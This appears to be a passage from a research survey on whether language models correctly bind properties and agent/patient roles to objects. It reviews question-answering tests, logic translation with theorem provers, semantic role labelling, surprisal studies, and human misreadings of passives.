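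Those scores are from early 2025, and they don't show that GPT-4o gave colours to the wrong objects. Kazemi and colleagues found that models scored below chance mostly because they ran out of output length, and their text degenerated before they reached a final answer. The task also requires updating, a separate skill from reading a property off a sentence.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that models can fail on texts of only two short sentences, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The models had to complete a statement about what one of the two people prepares or consumes, giving the object as their next word with no chance to reason first. There were 100 such texts, with four completions each. These texts link a person, an action and an object, but the problem is the same as with colours.

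When each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), most models were nearly perfect. When the facts were combined in one sentence, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models such as Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B regularly gave wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. A score of 75% would not be good evidence of success, because a model could reach it by getting one of the two facts about each object right and guessing the other.

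The models did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which states the same facts in one sentence with the object first. This suggests that the folded sentence, "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", isn't difficult just because it is longer and odder than the separate ones. Bogdan and Lindsey attribute the difficulty to having to attach two facts to the single word "food". They expect that a model allowed to reason in writing would often avoid this problem by restating the facts one at a time.

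Accuracy also depends on the number of pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models a list that assigned a one-word task to each of several entities, followed by distracting text, and then asked for one entity's task. With a single pair, 11 of the 12 models they examined most closely answered correctly 92% to 99% of the time. They then added pairs until accuracy fell halfway to chance, which would be 50% for a model that starts at 96% when chance is 4%.

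In a broader comparison of models with up to 12 billion parameters, the median model with a pre-2023 training recipe reached the halfway point at 3 pairs, and the median newer one at 16. So for many older models, a sentence with two objects was close to the limit. Size alone didn't help the Pythia family, which stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, however, the advantage of newer recipes disappeared once Ravulapalli and Chadha took size into account, though only three of the models in that analysis were new. The limits are also rough, since OPT-1.3B reached the halfway point at 10 pairs in one version of the test and at 38 in the other.

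None of these three studies used D(3,3) or the other sets with stacked adjectives. The best current models would probably have no trouble with "a clean red glass was placed on a modern dirty white table", but that is an inference from their success on similar tasks.

### What the questions cannot reach

The questions in both earlier studies cover every pairing of a property with an object, but not which object was in front of the other. A model could reverse this relation, putting the house in front of the car, and still have a structure accuracy of 100%. Adding "Was the car in front of the house?" and its reverse would easily fix this.

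Chaturvedi and Asher argue that no finite set of questions can rule out that a model has added something the text never mentioned, such as a cabinet or a king. A tester can ask about every property and object in the text, but there is no end to the things a model might add. The models that Chaturvedi and Asher fine-tuned to translate sentences into logic did add such things.

The objection is logically correct, but random sampling can reduce the problem. Suppose a tester asks about m properties or objects drawn at random from a long list of absent ones, and the model correctly says no each time. If the model would wrongly say yes to a fraction r of the list, the chance of getting m correct answers in a row would be (1 − r) to the power m. This falls below 5% once r is larger than about 3/m, so 300 correct answers with no errors make an error rate above 1% unlikely. This bound applies only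 to the kinds of things on the list, which will omit any the tester didn't think of, such as kings.

It is also unclear whether a model that writes a king into a formula would say yes to "Was there a king?", because Chaturvedi and Asher didn't ask it. The model may add the king only because it has to write a formula, in which case it could still understand the original sentence correctly.

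## Having the model write the structure out as logic or role labels

When a model translates a text into first-order logic, the translation shows every pairing at once, along with anything the model added to the text. Yes-or-no questions can't rule out such additions.

Chaturvedi and Asher also propose translation into logical formulas as a remedy. They suspect that general training and fine-tuning on ordinary question answering don't force a model to recover predicate-argument structure. Writing correct formulas does require that structure, so practicing translation might teach it. But translation may not teach the structure even if it is a good test for it, and the evidence for the two claims differs.

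### Training four models to write formulas

Chaturvedi and Asher fine-tuned the four larger models they had tested (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B). They trained them on the window and door sentences of D(1,1) and on FOLIO, a collection of 487 short stories that experts wrote and translated into logic.

They used QLoRA, a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that stores the original weights at low precision, leaves them unchanged and trains a small correction. Where the original model uses a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned one uses W + cBA, where c is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, training adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

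Each model got two scores. The first is the share of its formulas that exactly match the reference. For the second, structure accuracy, a program determines from each formula which predicate applies to which object.

Exact matching is a harsh standard because the same content can be written in many ways. The formula for the red car and the blue house has five pieces, which can be put in 120 orders, and swapping the names x and y throughout doubles that to 240 formulas with the same meaning. A scorer can remove these differences by first putting every formula into a standard order, but this doesn't remove differences in the choice of predicates.

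The reference formula can also be wrong. For "blue was not the colour of the glass but of the table", Chaturvedi and Asher list a formula that gives the table the other colour instead of blue. This may be a misprint, but if the scorer used that formula, it would have marked a correct translation as an error on one of the 20 templates in the D(1,1) test.

### How the formulas go wrong

Chaturvedi and Asher illustrate several of the errors with "big, red, shiny car":

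| Result | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correct | Big(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ Shiny(x) ∧ Car(x) |
| Predicates glued together | BigRedShiny(x) ∧ Car(x) |
| Predicates glued, noun treated as a name | BigRedShiny(Car) |
| Predicate dropped | Big(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ Car(x) |

Gluing is the mildest of these, since a program can split BigRedShiny at the capital letters and recover the three properties, so structure accuracy can be much higher than exact match. On D(1,1), 48.0% of Mistral-7B's formulas matched the reference exactly, but 85.7% had the right structure. On D(3,3), the figures were 0.6% and 20.5%. Llama-3-8B glued properties together much less often, and scored 28.6% and 29.1% on D(3,3).

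The models may have learned from FOLIO to combine words into one predicate, as it sometimes does with phrases like "very large". Combining them is reasonable in that case, because "very" isn't a property of the object. Splitting a phrase can also introduce errors, since splitting FakeGun(x) into Fake(x) and Gun(x) would wrongly imply that x is a gun.

Dropped predicates are worse, because no program can restore them from the formula. The models also failed to express relations such as "in front of" correctly, and sometimes got the quantifiers wrong, the symbols that introduce the variables. For example, writing ∀x ("for every x") instead of ∃x could turn "there is a red car" into "everything is a red car". Quantifier errors were rare in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

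Those two models instead added things that were not in the sentence. For "a clean red glass was placed on a modern dirty white table", one formula gave the glass and the table all the right properties, then added a second table with the property DontMindIfImWhite. It also left out the relation that puts the glass on the table.

The formula for "a vintage blue glass was placed on a modern dirty red table" was even stranger. Its first object was both a vintage blue glass and a modern, dirty, red table. Its second was a vintage blue glass, a cabinet and a queen all at once, and its third was a vintage blue glass, a toilet and a king.

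That formula wrongly gives its first object, the glass, everything that belongs to the table. But Chaturvedi and Asher's list of errors has no separate entry for a property that moves from one object to the other. Most of the errors they describe involve losing, gluing together or inventing parts of the formula. Low structure accuracy in translation therefore doesn't measure how often a model confuses two objects.

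Models that glued more tended to invent less. Mistral-7B, which glued the most, invented content in only 2 of 1,368 formulas for D(3,1), while Llama-2-13B did so in 197. This may be because a model that writes each property separately has to produce a longer list and has more chances to continue it past the end.

### More training, more invention

All four models had structure accuracies between 85.7% and 92.3% on D(1,1). Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 90.5% on D(1,1) to 58.4% on D(2,1) and 29.1% on D(3,3).

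Chaturvedi and Asher trained another copy of Llama-3-8B with the window and door sentences of D(2,1) added. Its structure accuracy on D(3,3) was 51.7%, although it had never trained on an object with three adjectives in these templates. On D(3,2), accuracy rose from 41.7% to 56.1%. This is the best evidence that a model can learn something general from translation, since training on a few examples with two adjectives improved its accuracy on examples with three.

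But with the extra examples, more of the formulas also contained invented content. On D(2,1), the share rose from about 20% (126 of 640) to about 26% (135 of 512). On D(1,1), it rose from 7.5% (33 of 440) to about 14% (62 of 440).

Structure accuracy doesn't fully penalize invention. On D(1,1), the retrained model got the structure right in 91.8% of cases, or about 404 of 440, but it also invented content in 62. Those counts add up to 26 more than the total, so at least that many formulas must have counted as correct despite containing something that wasn't in the text. That makes sense if the score checks only the predicates in the original sentence. A tester who wants the full benefit of translation therefore has to report invention separately, as Chaturvedi and Asher do.

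### Does translation beat questioning?

Chaturvedi and Asher conclude that translation is better suited than question answering to learning predicate-argument structure, but their structure accuracies support this for only one of the four models. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent for translation, then for question answering, with the latter averaged over the two question wordings.

| Sentences | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
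|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(1,1) | 85.7 / 59.0 | 88.6 / 25.2 | 92.3 / 62.6 | 90.5 / 56.5 |
| D(2,1) | 27.2 / 41.2 | 9.7 / 11.6 | 41.4 / 51.7 | 58.4 / 43.2 |
| D(2,2) | 22.3 / 51.7 | 11.2 / 22.7 | 44.6 / 54.6 | 70.0 / 35.0 |
| D(3,1) | 23.0 / 20.2 | 12.2 / 2.6 | 38.3 / 36.1 | 42.0 / 23.4 |
| D(3,2) | 21.6 / 31.7 | 7.0 / 6.1 | 36.6 / 47.6 | 41.7 / 21.8 |
| D(3,3) | 20.5 / 48.5 | 6.2 / 13.4 | 45.1 / 49.6 | 29.1 / 20.8 |

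Translation does better than questioning in every comparison on D(1,1), where the models had practised the constructions. On the other five sets it does better in only 9 of 20 comparisons, and five of those nine are for Llama-3-8B. For Mistral-7B on D(3,3), questioning gives more than twice the structure accuracy of translation. Llama-2-13B does better with questioning on every set except D(1,1) and D(3,1).

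The comparison also changes the task and the training together, since the models were fine-tuned for translation but only prompted for the questions. Chaturvedi and Asher use these scores to argue both that translation is better than questioning and that fine-tuning is better than prompting, but the scores can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require fine-tuning the same models on questions about the same window and door sentences. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on such questions and did worse on longer sentences, but they are much smaller models with a different design.

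The two scores also measure slightly different things. A translation has to include the relation between the objects, which the questions left out. The model must also produce each predicate in a translation, whereas a question supplies the predicate and requires only a yes or no. So Mistral-7B's poor translations don't show that it failed to track which object was red, and its scores on the questions suggest that in many cases it succeeded.

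Results from the retrained Llama-3-8B support translation as a remedy, but Chaturvedi and Asher didn't test whether a model that had learned to translate also answered questions better.

They did try one remedy that acted on a model's internal vectors. In the smaller encoder models, they found that a noun's internal representation gave more weight to the predicates that applied to it. To strengthen this link, they added a term to the training loss, a method borrowed from physics-informed networks, which are penalized for violating a known equation. The added term didn't improve the models' answers to questions. Since the link was already there, the errors may have arisen when the models used it, but this loss may equally have been a poor way to strengthen it.

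### Passing the formulas to a theorem prover

Researchers can also give a formula to a theorem prover, a program that uses the rules of logic to work out what follows from it. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate premises and a conclusion into formulas, then passed these to a prover called Prover9. The prover returned true, false or uncertain, and they took the most common result from ten attempts as the answer.

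They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in ordinary language. On FOLIO, the open model StarCoder+ scored 56.0% with the prover and 41.8% with chain of thought, and GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% and 54.9%. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with chain of thought, but the difference was not statistically significant. On ProofWriter, a set of artificial problems with short sentences, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with the prover, 26 points higher than with chain of thought.

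In another condition, the model wrote the formulas and then gave the answer itself, which didn't appear to help. The gains came from the prover, so writing the structure out was not enough to make these 2023 models reason better with it.

Some translation errors keep a prover from reaching a valid conclusion. In one example, the model compressed a description of Heinrich Schmidt into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician. A person would infer that he was German, but the prover treats NaziGermanPolitician and German as unrelated predicates, so it returned "uncertain". *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) gives a similar case in which a translation uses both "ash" and "ashCloud" for the same thing, so a valid conclusion no longer follows.

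Losing information was more common than inventing it. When GPT-4 with the prover answered true or false on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly identified only 60% of the true and false cases, compared with 75% for chain of thought, because missing information usually led it to answer "uncertain". This differs from the Llama-3-8B result with queens and kings, perhaps because GPT-4 was a much stronger model and was given eight examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned.

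Software can detect some errors without knowing what the sentence meant. Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 38% of StarCoder+'s formulas, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's. The most common error was using one symbol with different numbers of arguments, as in Summer(July4) and Loves(Alex, Summer). *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the errors a parser can catch, but notes that parsers and provers can't automatically detect a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

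Wrong pairings are among the harder translation errors to catch, because the formula is still grammatical. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists swapped arguments, R(b, a) where the text means R(a, b), among the ways a translation can fail. If the text put the car in front of the house and the model wrote InFrontOf(house, car), the prover would validly derive that the house is in front of the car, and its reliability would make the error look more trustworthy.

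### What newer models score, and against what

By 2025, published results on translating sentences into logic seemed to conflict. GPT-4 had scored 52% on FOLIO without examples and 62% with them, but about 80% on MALLS, a collection of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 had generated. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the conflict to the scoring. FOLIO's test counted a whole story as wrong when the formulas gave the wrong conclusion, even if the model had mistranslated only one sentence.

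MALLS used a score that treats each predicate as a simple statement that is true or false, regardless of its arguments. The score is the share of true-false combinations on which the model's formula and the reference agree. For the car sentence, both the correct formula and one with the colours swapped reduce to:

Red ∧ Car ∧ Blue ∧ House ∧ InFrontOf

The swapped formula would therefore get a perfect score. Whatever this measures, it can't be used to look for wrong pairings.

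Brunello and colleagues instead gave the model a list of predicates with their meanings, and used a solver to check whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the reference. This check ignores the order of the formula's parts but catches a swap, because a scene with a red car in front of a blue house makes the correct formula true but can make the swapped one false. OpenAI's o3-mini got 94% right on 159 textbook exercises and 80% on premises from FOLIO. Qwen3-8B, about the same size as Llama-3-8B, got 84% and 72% without fine-tuning for the task.

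Giving the model a list of predicates makes the task easier. In Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, the older model Flan-T5-XXL scored 55% without a list and 70% with an imperfect one. A list is also useful for testing binding. Listing Red, Blue, Car, House and InFrontOf discourages the model from gluing predicates together or inventing new ones, but it does not reveal which object was red, because the list is the same for the right and wrong pairings. Chaturvedi and Asher suggest a similar limit on predicates to reduce invention.

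The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same method, a supplied list plus an equivalence check. It shows why with the sentence "every student passed some exam". One translation uses a relation Passed(x, y) between students and exams, another uses a single predicate PassedSomeExam(x), and a third adds grades. All three can be correct, but the second has no variable for the exam, so it can't record which exam a student passed. A glued predicate can therefore be a legitimate choice of detail, unless the task requires the parts separately.

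Even an equivalence check is only as reliable as its reference formulas. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) inspected FOLIO's validation set by hand for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* and found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 entries (42.5%). Some entries are whole stories, so the share of wrong sentences is lower, about 18% if each faulty entry has one wrong sentence. They also found 42 errors in 100 entries from MALLS, and predicates that merge separate claims into one, such as WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents.

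Correcting the reference formulas raised the FOLIO score of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, from 50.9% to 74.2%. It scored 82.7% on the FOLIO sentences with only one defensible reading and 93.9% on the equivalent part of MALLS. FOLIO was split at random into three parts, so the training part probably has similar errors. Chaturvedi and Asher's models may therefore have learned from quite a few faulty formulas, which is another reason not to attribute all their failures to a poor grasp of structure.

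These newer scores show that current models translate much better than those from 2023 and 2024, but they are weak evidence about binding in particular. In the 2025 benchmark, models also had to pick the right formula from a set with small alterations, and o3-mini did so at least 95% of the time. The alterations changed a connective, a quantifier or a negation, but none moved a predicate to another object or reversed a relation. A set of formulas that differed only in which predicates went with which objects would be easy to generate and would test binding directly.

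### Checking a formula without a reference

In practice there is usually no reference formula, so Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, 2026) have a model translate a text into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If not, a model identifies the step that failed, repairs it and repeats the later steps.

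This method was tested on 150 traffic rules from Texas statutes, which are much harder than sentences about cars and houses. Claude Opus 4.6 produced equivalent formulas 44.7% of the time before repair and 85.3% after it. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.3% to 90.7% when Claude diagnosed the errors.

The check can miss a wrong pairing made in the first translation. Suppose the model misreads the car sentence and writes a formula for a blue car in front of a red house. The English version will repeat the mistake, and the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues likewise point out that the check passes if the first translation drops a condition and the English version omits it too.

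Comparing the original text with the English version would catch the swap. The paper does this with a smaller inference model trained on MNLI, but acknowledges that the model is biased towards word overlap, the shortcut that HANS exposed in BERT, so it could easily miss a swap. Asking a strong current model about each pairing in the original sentence would be a better safeguard.

### Role labels

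Role labels give the model less room to invent content, because it marks words that are already in the sentence. In *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model first marks each predicate, usually a verb, then labels that predicate's arguments with roles such as ARG0 and ARG1.

Before each step, a program looks up the words in the dataset's guidelines and adds their explanations to the prompt (retrieval). After each step, the model checks and corrects its own output, which it was also fine-tuned to do.

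An answer counts as correct only if the predicate, the argument and the role all match the reference. The score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of the reference answers that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On newspaper text from the CoNLL-2009 collection, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 89.07, against 88.70 for the best earlier system in the comparison, which used BERT. On text from other sources it scored 81.14, against 80.40. These margins are small. When the test supplied the predicates, an earlier system with RoBERTa and added syntactic information scored higher, at 92.83 against Llama's 91.89.

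Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B scored 2.17 on the newspaper text. The task requires an unfamiliar set of labels and exact formatting as well as knowing who did what to whom, so the low score doesn't show that the model lacked that knowledge. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT scored 84.8 on the same collection when it was given the predicates and similar solved examples in the prompt. Much of what a model needs is evidently an explanation of the task.

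Retrieved information about predicates and self-correction both helped moderately. On a Chinese collection, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.31 with all the aids, 85.92 without the retrieved information and 87.05 without self-correction. Removing all the aids, including the descriptions of roles, reduced the score to 80.39. Self-correction worked best with one or two rounds, and further rounds made the output worse. The published examples of self-correction mostly restore a missing word, repair a label or adjust where an argument begins, so they aren't evidence that a model can notice when it has swapped agent and patient.

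An F1 of 89 is also less impressive for whole sentences. The newspaper test has about nine role assignments per sentence, and the model's recall was 88.2%. If its omissions were independent, it would find all nine in only about a third of sentences:

0.882⁹ ≈ 0.32

A system could also get much of its score on ordinary text like this from word meanings alone, so reversible sentences would better test whether it can tell agent from patient.

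## Swapping agent and patient and watching the model's predictions

Questions, formulas and role labels all give the model a task, and a model can fail at a task for reasons that have nothing to do with who did what. A simpler test uses what a language model does anyway, which is to predict words. The tester swaps two nouns in a sentence, keeps every other word, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two versions. The usual example is:

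- The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served.
- The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served.

Waitresses usually serve customers, so "served" should be more probable in the first sentence. To predict this from the structure, a model has to identify the waitress as the agent in one sentence and the patient in the other, and combine that with information about what usually happens in restaurants. Reversible sentences work well in a test with questions but not here, because a model with perfect grammar would have no basis for assigning a higher probability to a tiger punching a panther than to the reverse.

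Researchers often convert the probability of the verb to surprisal, which is higher for less expected words:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

If a model gives "served" a probability of 20% in the first sentence and 5% in the second, the surprisals are 2.3 and 4.3 bits. The 2-bit difference is the effect of the swap, and it would be zero for a model that ignored the order of the nouns.

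Another option is to score the whole sentence by adding up the log probabilities of its words. But this score can favour the sensible version even if the model doesn't track who did what to whom. Statistics about neighbouring words could be enough for a model to score "the teacher bought the laptop" above "the laptop bought the teacher". The model may give "the teacher" a higher probability at the start of a sentence, and "bought the laptop" is probably far more common in its training data than "bought the teacher". Scoring only the verb reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because "waitress had served" is also a more common phrase than "customer had served".

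### BERT and the waitress

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) took 88 sentences of this kind from an experiment on people, hid the final verb and had two versions of BERT predict it. The smaller version, with 110 million parameters, gave the verb a higher probability in the sentence it fit than in the swapped one 75.0% of the time. The larger version, with 340 million, did so 86.4% of the time.

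Many of the differences were tiny. When Ettinger counted only those above one percentage point, the figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. People who filled in the same blanks chose the fitting verb 23 percentage points more often, on average, in the right sentence than in the swapped one. The threshold is hard to meet, though, when many verbs could complete the sentence. A verb with a probability of 1.2% in the right sentence and 0.3% in the swapped one is four times as likely in the right sentence, but the model still fails because the difference is below one percentage point.

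For the restaurant sentences, both models' top prediction was "served" in either order, but the swap lowered its probability by 60 percentage points in the larger model and 37 in the smaller one. So the models responded to the swap but did not predict a more fitting verb for what a customer does to a waitress, such as "tipped". Ettinger likewise attributes the error to weak knowledge of events, or of what the roles imply, rather than an inability to distinguish the word orders.

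The smaller model may not have been combining the two nouns much. Ettinger replaced one noun at a time with a neutral word and measured how often the model's top five guesses included people's favourite verb. In the smaller model, the rate fell from 27.3% to 26.1% when the object was replaced and to 22.7% when the subject was replaced. In the larger model, it fell from 37.5% to 18.2% without the object and 21.6% without the subject, so that model was relying on both nouns.

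### Onions that chop chefs

A low score on Ettinger's test could mean that a model missed the roles or lacked the event knowledge. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) avoided this ambiguity by examining BERT's internal vectors instead of its predictions. They trained a probe for each layer to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary text. Then they tested the probes on sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the onion chopped the chef".

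In BERT's early layers, the probes' answers depended largely on the noun itself, so they tended to label "chef" as a subject regardless of its position. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns with high accuracy in both the original and the swapped sentences. Since the two sentences in each pair contain the same words, the difference in classification must come from word order.

The team shuffled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Probes trained and tested on these sentences were close to chance for nouns in unusual roles, so knowing roughly which noun came earlier wasn't enough to identify those roles. The probes still did well on nouns in their usual roles, which a probe can classify from the word alone. Most nouns in ordinary text are in their usual roles, since grammar is often redundant with word meaning. An average over all nouns would therefore have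 hidden BERT's use of word order.

GPT-2 gave similar results, but they are harder to interpret because its vector at the first noun can't reflect the verb that follows. Both models' results also carry the caveat that a subject is not always an agent, since the subject of a passive sentence is not the one acting.

### Impossible and unlikely events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used the probabilities of whole sentences to test five models without fine-tuning. Swapping agent and patient produced an impossible event in 128 pairs, such as a laptop buying a teacher, and a merely unlikely one in 129 pairs, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. A smaller set of 38 pairs had clearer cases with two people, such as a criminal arresting a cop. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the sensible version scored higher.

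| | Impossible after the swap | Unlikely after the swap | Cop and criminal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B | 97 | 84 | 89 |
| GPT-J-6B | 93 | 75 | 82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 95 | 74 | 84 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98 | 78 | 79 |
| BERT-large | 95 | 77 | 89 |
| People | 100 | 95 | 100 |

The human figures are slightly inflated because they come from average ratings, with at least 18 people per sentence in the main set, and because Kauf and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't rate the impossible events clearly lower than the possible ones. Still, people had little trouble with the pairs involving unlikely events, while the models got between a sixth and a quarter of them wrong.

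A model can easily reject impossible events without working out roles, using only the fact that laptops don't buy things. A small recurrent network trained on only a million words got 80% of the impossible pairs right but was at chance on the unlikely ones. The second column is therefore the better test. In a wider comparison of seven one-directional models, accuracy on the unlikely pairs rose steadily with size, up to MPT's 30 billion parameters.

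Some errors were reasonable. Most of the models preferred "the dentist assisted the orderly" to the reverse, and so did the human raters. But at most one of the five models got "the craftsman taught the trainee" or "the lion chased the tour-guide" right, and people found both of those clear. (The hyphen in "tour-guide" may have contributed.)

Kauf and colleagues also report that the models generalized well between active and passive, because the scores of the two versions correlated at 0.79 to 0.93. This is weak evidence that the models track roles, since the scores of a sentence and its role-swapped version also correlated strongly, at up to 0.95, which means that the scores mostly reflect which words a sentence contains. How often the models chose the sensible version is more informative, and they did so about as often in the passive as in the active.

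### A verb the model has never met

A model that has seen each verb many times in both active and passive sentences may do well on both without a general rule that connects them. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (Wilson, Petty and Frank, 2023) tested this by teaching invented words to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

One experiment used two new nouns, "thax" for something one sprays or loads and "gorx" for the place where it ends up. The models were trained on 12 sentences like "I sprayed the thax onto the door" and tested on 78 constructions, including "the gorx was sprayed with the thax". They put the right noun in the right place 81.0% to 89.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 4.5 to 9.7 points lower when the order of the roles differed from the training sentences.

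Wilson and colleagues let training change only the vectors of the new words. The vector for "thax" ended up close to those of words for substances, and the vector for "gorx" ended up close to those of words for countable things. The models could therefore treat "thax" much like "paint" and use what they had already learned about where "paint" can appear in a sentence.

With a new verb, "blorked", this strategy shouldn't work. Wilson and colleagues chose six nouns as its agents and six as its patients, picking nouns that the models didn't already favour in either position. The models trained on active sentences only. If mushrooms are among the things that gamers blork, the test sentences and the percentages of correct placements look like this:

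| Test sentence | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, agent first: "The gamer blorked the mushroom" | 75.5 | 66.7 | 74.8 |
| Active, patient first: "Which mushroom has the gamer blorked?" | 54.2 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| Passive, agent first: "Which gamer was the mushroom blorked by?" | 54.4 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Passive, patient first: "The mushroom was blorked by the gamer" | 55.7 | 39.5 | 39.9 |

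The models seem to have learned that the agent comes before the verb and the patient after it. In the second and third rows, both nouns come before the verb, so this pattern doesn't fit and the scores are near chance. In the simple passive, the patient comes before the verb and the agent after it, so the pattern reverses the roles, and two of the three models scored well below chance. One retrained copy of BERT got only 21.4% of these sentences right.

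The models may have shown the reversed pattern on passives because they took "blorked" for a verb that has no passive, like "cost" (English doesn't allow "five dollars are cost by five tickets"). When Wilson and colleagues tested "cost" itself, the models showed the same pattern. But this doesn't explain the second row, because even "cost" allows "it was five dollars that the ticket cost".

The 2023 study had to assume that people would pass this test, but Wilson and Frank later confirmed it with the white things that blorked red things. Some of their training sentences put the patient first, so word order alone wouldn't work. The results for people favoured "no difference between active and passive" by about 16 to 1. That analysis included the 40 people who had learned the verb and excluded 16 others, most of whom had failed to learn the pattern in training. Excluding them seems fair, since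 the models also trained until they stopped improving.

When the nouns suggested drinking, Llama 3.2 1B even did better on passives than on actives. Wilson and Frank didn't test whether a large current model could learn the verb from examples in its prompt.

### One relation, two ways to break it

If a model works out roles in general, it should notice a misfit however the sentence produces it. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, used this idea to separate computing roles from recognizing familiar word combinations. They measured surprisal at the verb in seven models from the GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa families, with three kinds of change:

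| Change | Verb fits | Verb doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns | which customer the waitress had served | which waitress the customer had served |
| Change the verb's form | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring |
| Replace a noun | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |

The first two changes keep the same nouns but put someone or something in a role it doesn't suit. The third introduces a new noun but keeps the roles the same, which shows how strongly a model responds to word meanings. Both nouns in the swapped pairs are animate, so a model can't succeed by relying on the fact that laptops don't buy things.

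Swapping the nouns had the weakest effect, and none in the smallest GPT-2. Replacing a noun had a larger effect, and changing the verb's form had by far the largest in every model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models weren't using one general process for roles, since they treated two versions of the same problem so differently.

The comparison isn't quite even, because both swapped sentences use the same word, "served", while "devoured" and "devouring" are different words, and one may be rarer or harder to predict after "was". A model that computed roles perfectly could therefore still show unequal effects. The weak response to swaps is more convincing on its own, because the familiar phrase "waitress had served" should have helped the models there.

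Lee and colleagues then tested whether the models had failed to distinguish the subject from the object. In the smallest GPT-2, they picked the attention head that attended most to the subject when processing the verb. It gave 53% of its attention to the subject and 18% to the object. Swapping the two nouns barely changed these figures. They infer that the model represented the roles but did not use them to predict the verb. That may be right, but in these sentences the subject always comes just before the verb, so a head that attended to the nearest noun would produce the same figures.

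### People make role errors too

Lee and colleagues took their three kinds of change from research on the N400, a brain response that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word and is normally larger when the word is less expected. When a reader reaches "served", the N400 is about the same in the original and the swapped sentence. It also doesn't grow at the odd "devouring", but it does when a noun is replaced. So people's first reaction to a verb depends more on which nouns they have read than on who did what. They use the roles when they have more time, as their answers to Ettinger's fill-in-the-blank sentences show.

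The smallest GPT-2 resembles people's first reaction when the nouns are swapped or replaced. The larger models are closer to people's considered judgement, but no model that Lee and colleagues tested matched the human pattern across all three changes.

People's final interpretations can also be wrong. *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?* reports that participants in a 2003 experiment by Fernanda Ferreira reversed the roles in implausible passives such as "the dog was bitten by the man" on around 25% of trials. *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming* (Christianson, Luke and Ferreira, 2010) replicated the finding with sentences like "the angler was caught by the fish", which people misread more often than plausible passives or actives of either kind. *(Mis)interpretations of implausible passive sentences pattern with N400 amplitudes* (Rabovsky, Matsuki and McRae) linked such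 misreadings to the N400.

People also fall back on word order. If the first noun could be either agent or patient, readers tend to take it as the agent until a later word corrects them. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* reports that the models' surprisal predicted the brain's response to such corrections only when the researchers added this preference.

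Researchers still disagree about how often people really misread a sentence. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, found that Germans answering yes-or-no questions mostly took implausible passives literally. Participants made many more errors on sentences that put the object first, a grammatical but less common order in German. Some researchers think people make such errors while answering the question, after understanding the sentence correctly.

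Another possibility is that they aren't errors at all. In the noisy-channel model, a reader assumes that speakers make slips and looks for the sentence that the speaker most likely intended:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended becomes perceived)

Suppose the sensible version of a sentence is 1,000 times as likely as the literal one. If speakers swap two nouns by mistake once in 10,000 sentences, the literal reading is ten times as probable as the sensible one. But if they drop a small word like "to" once in 500 sentences, the sensible reading is twice as probable as the literal one. This would explain an earlier result that Bader and Meng describe. People rarely reinterpreted sentences like "the ball kicked the girl", but about half the time they took "the mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle.

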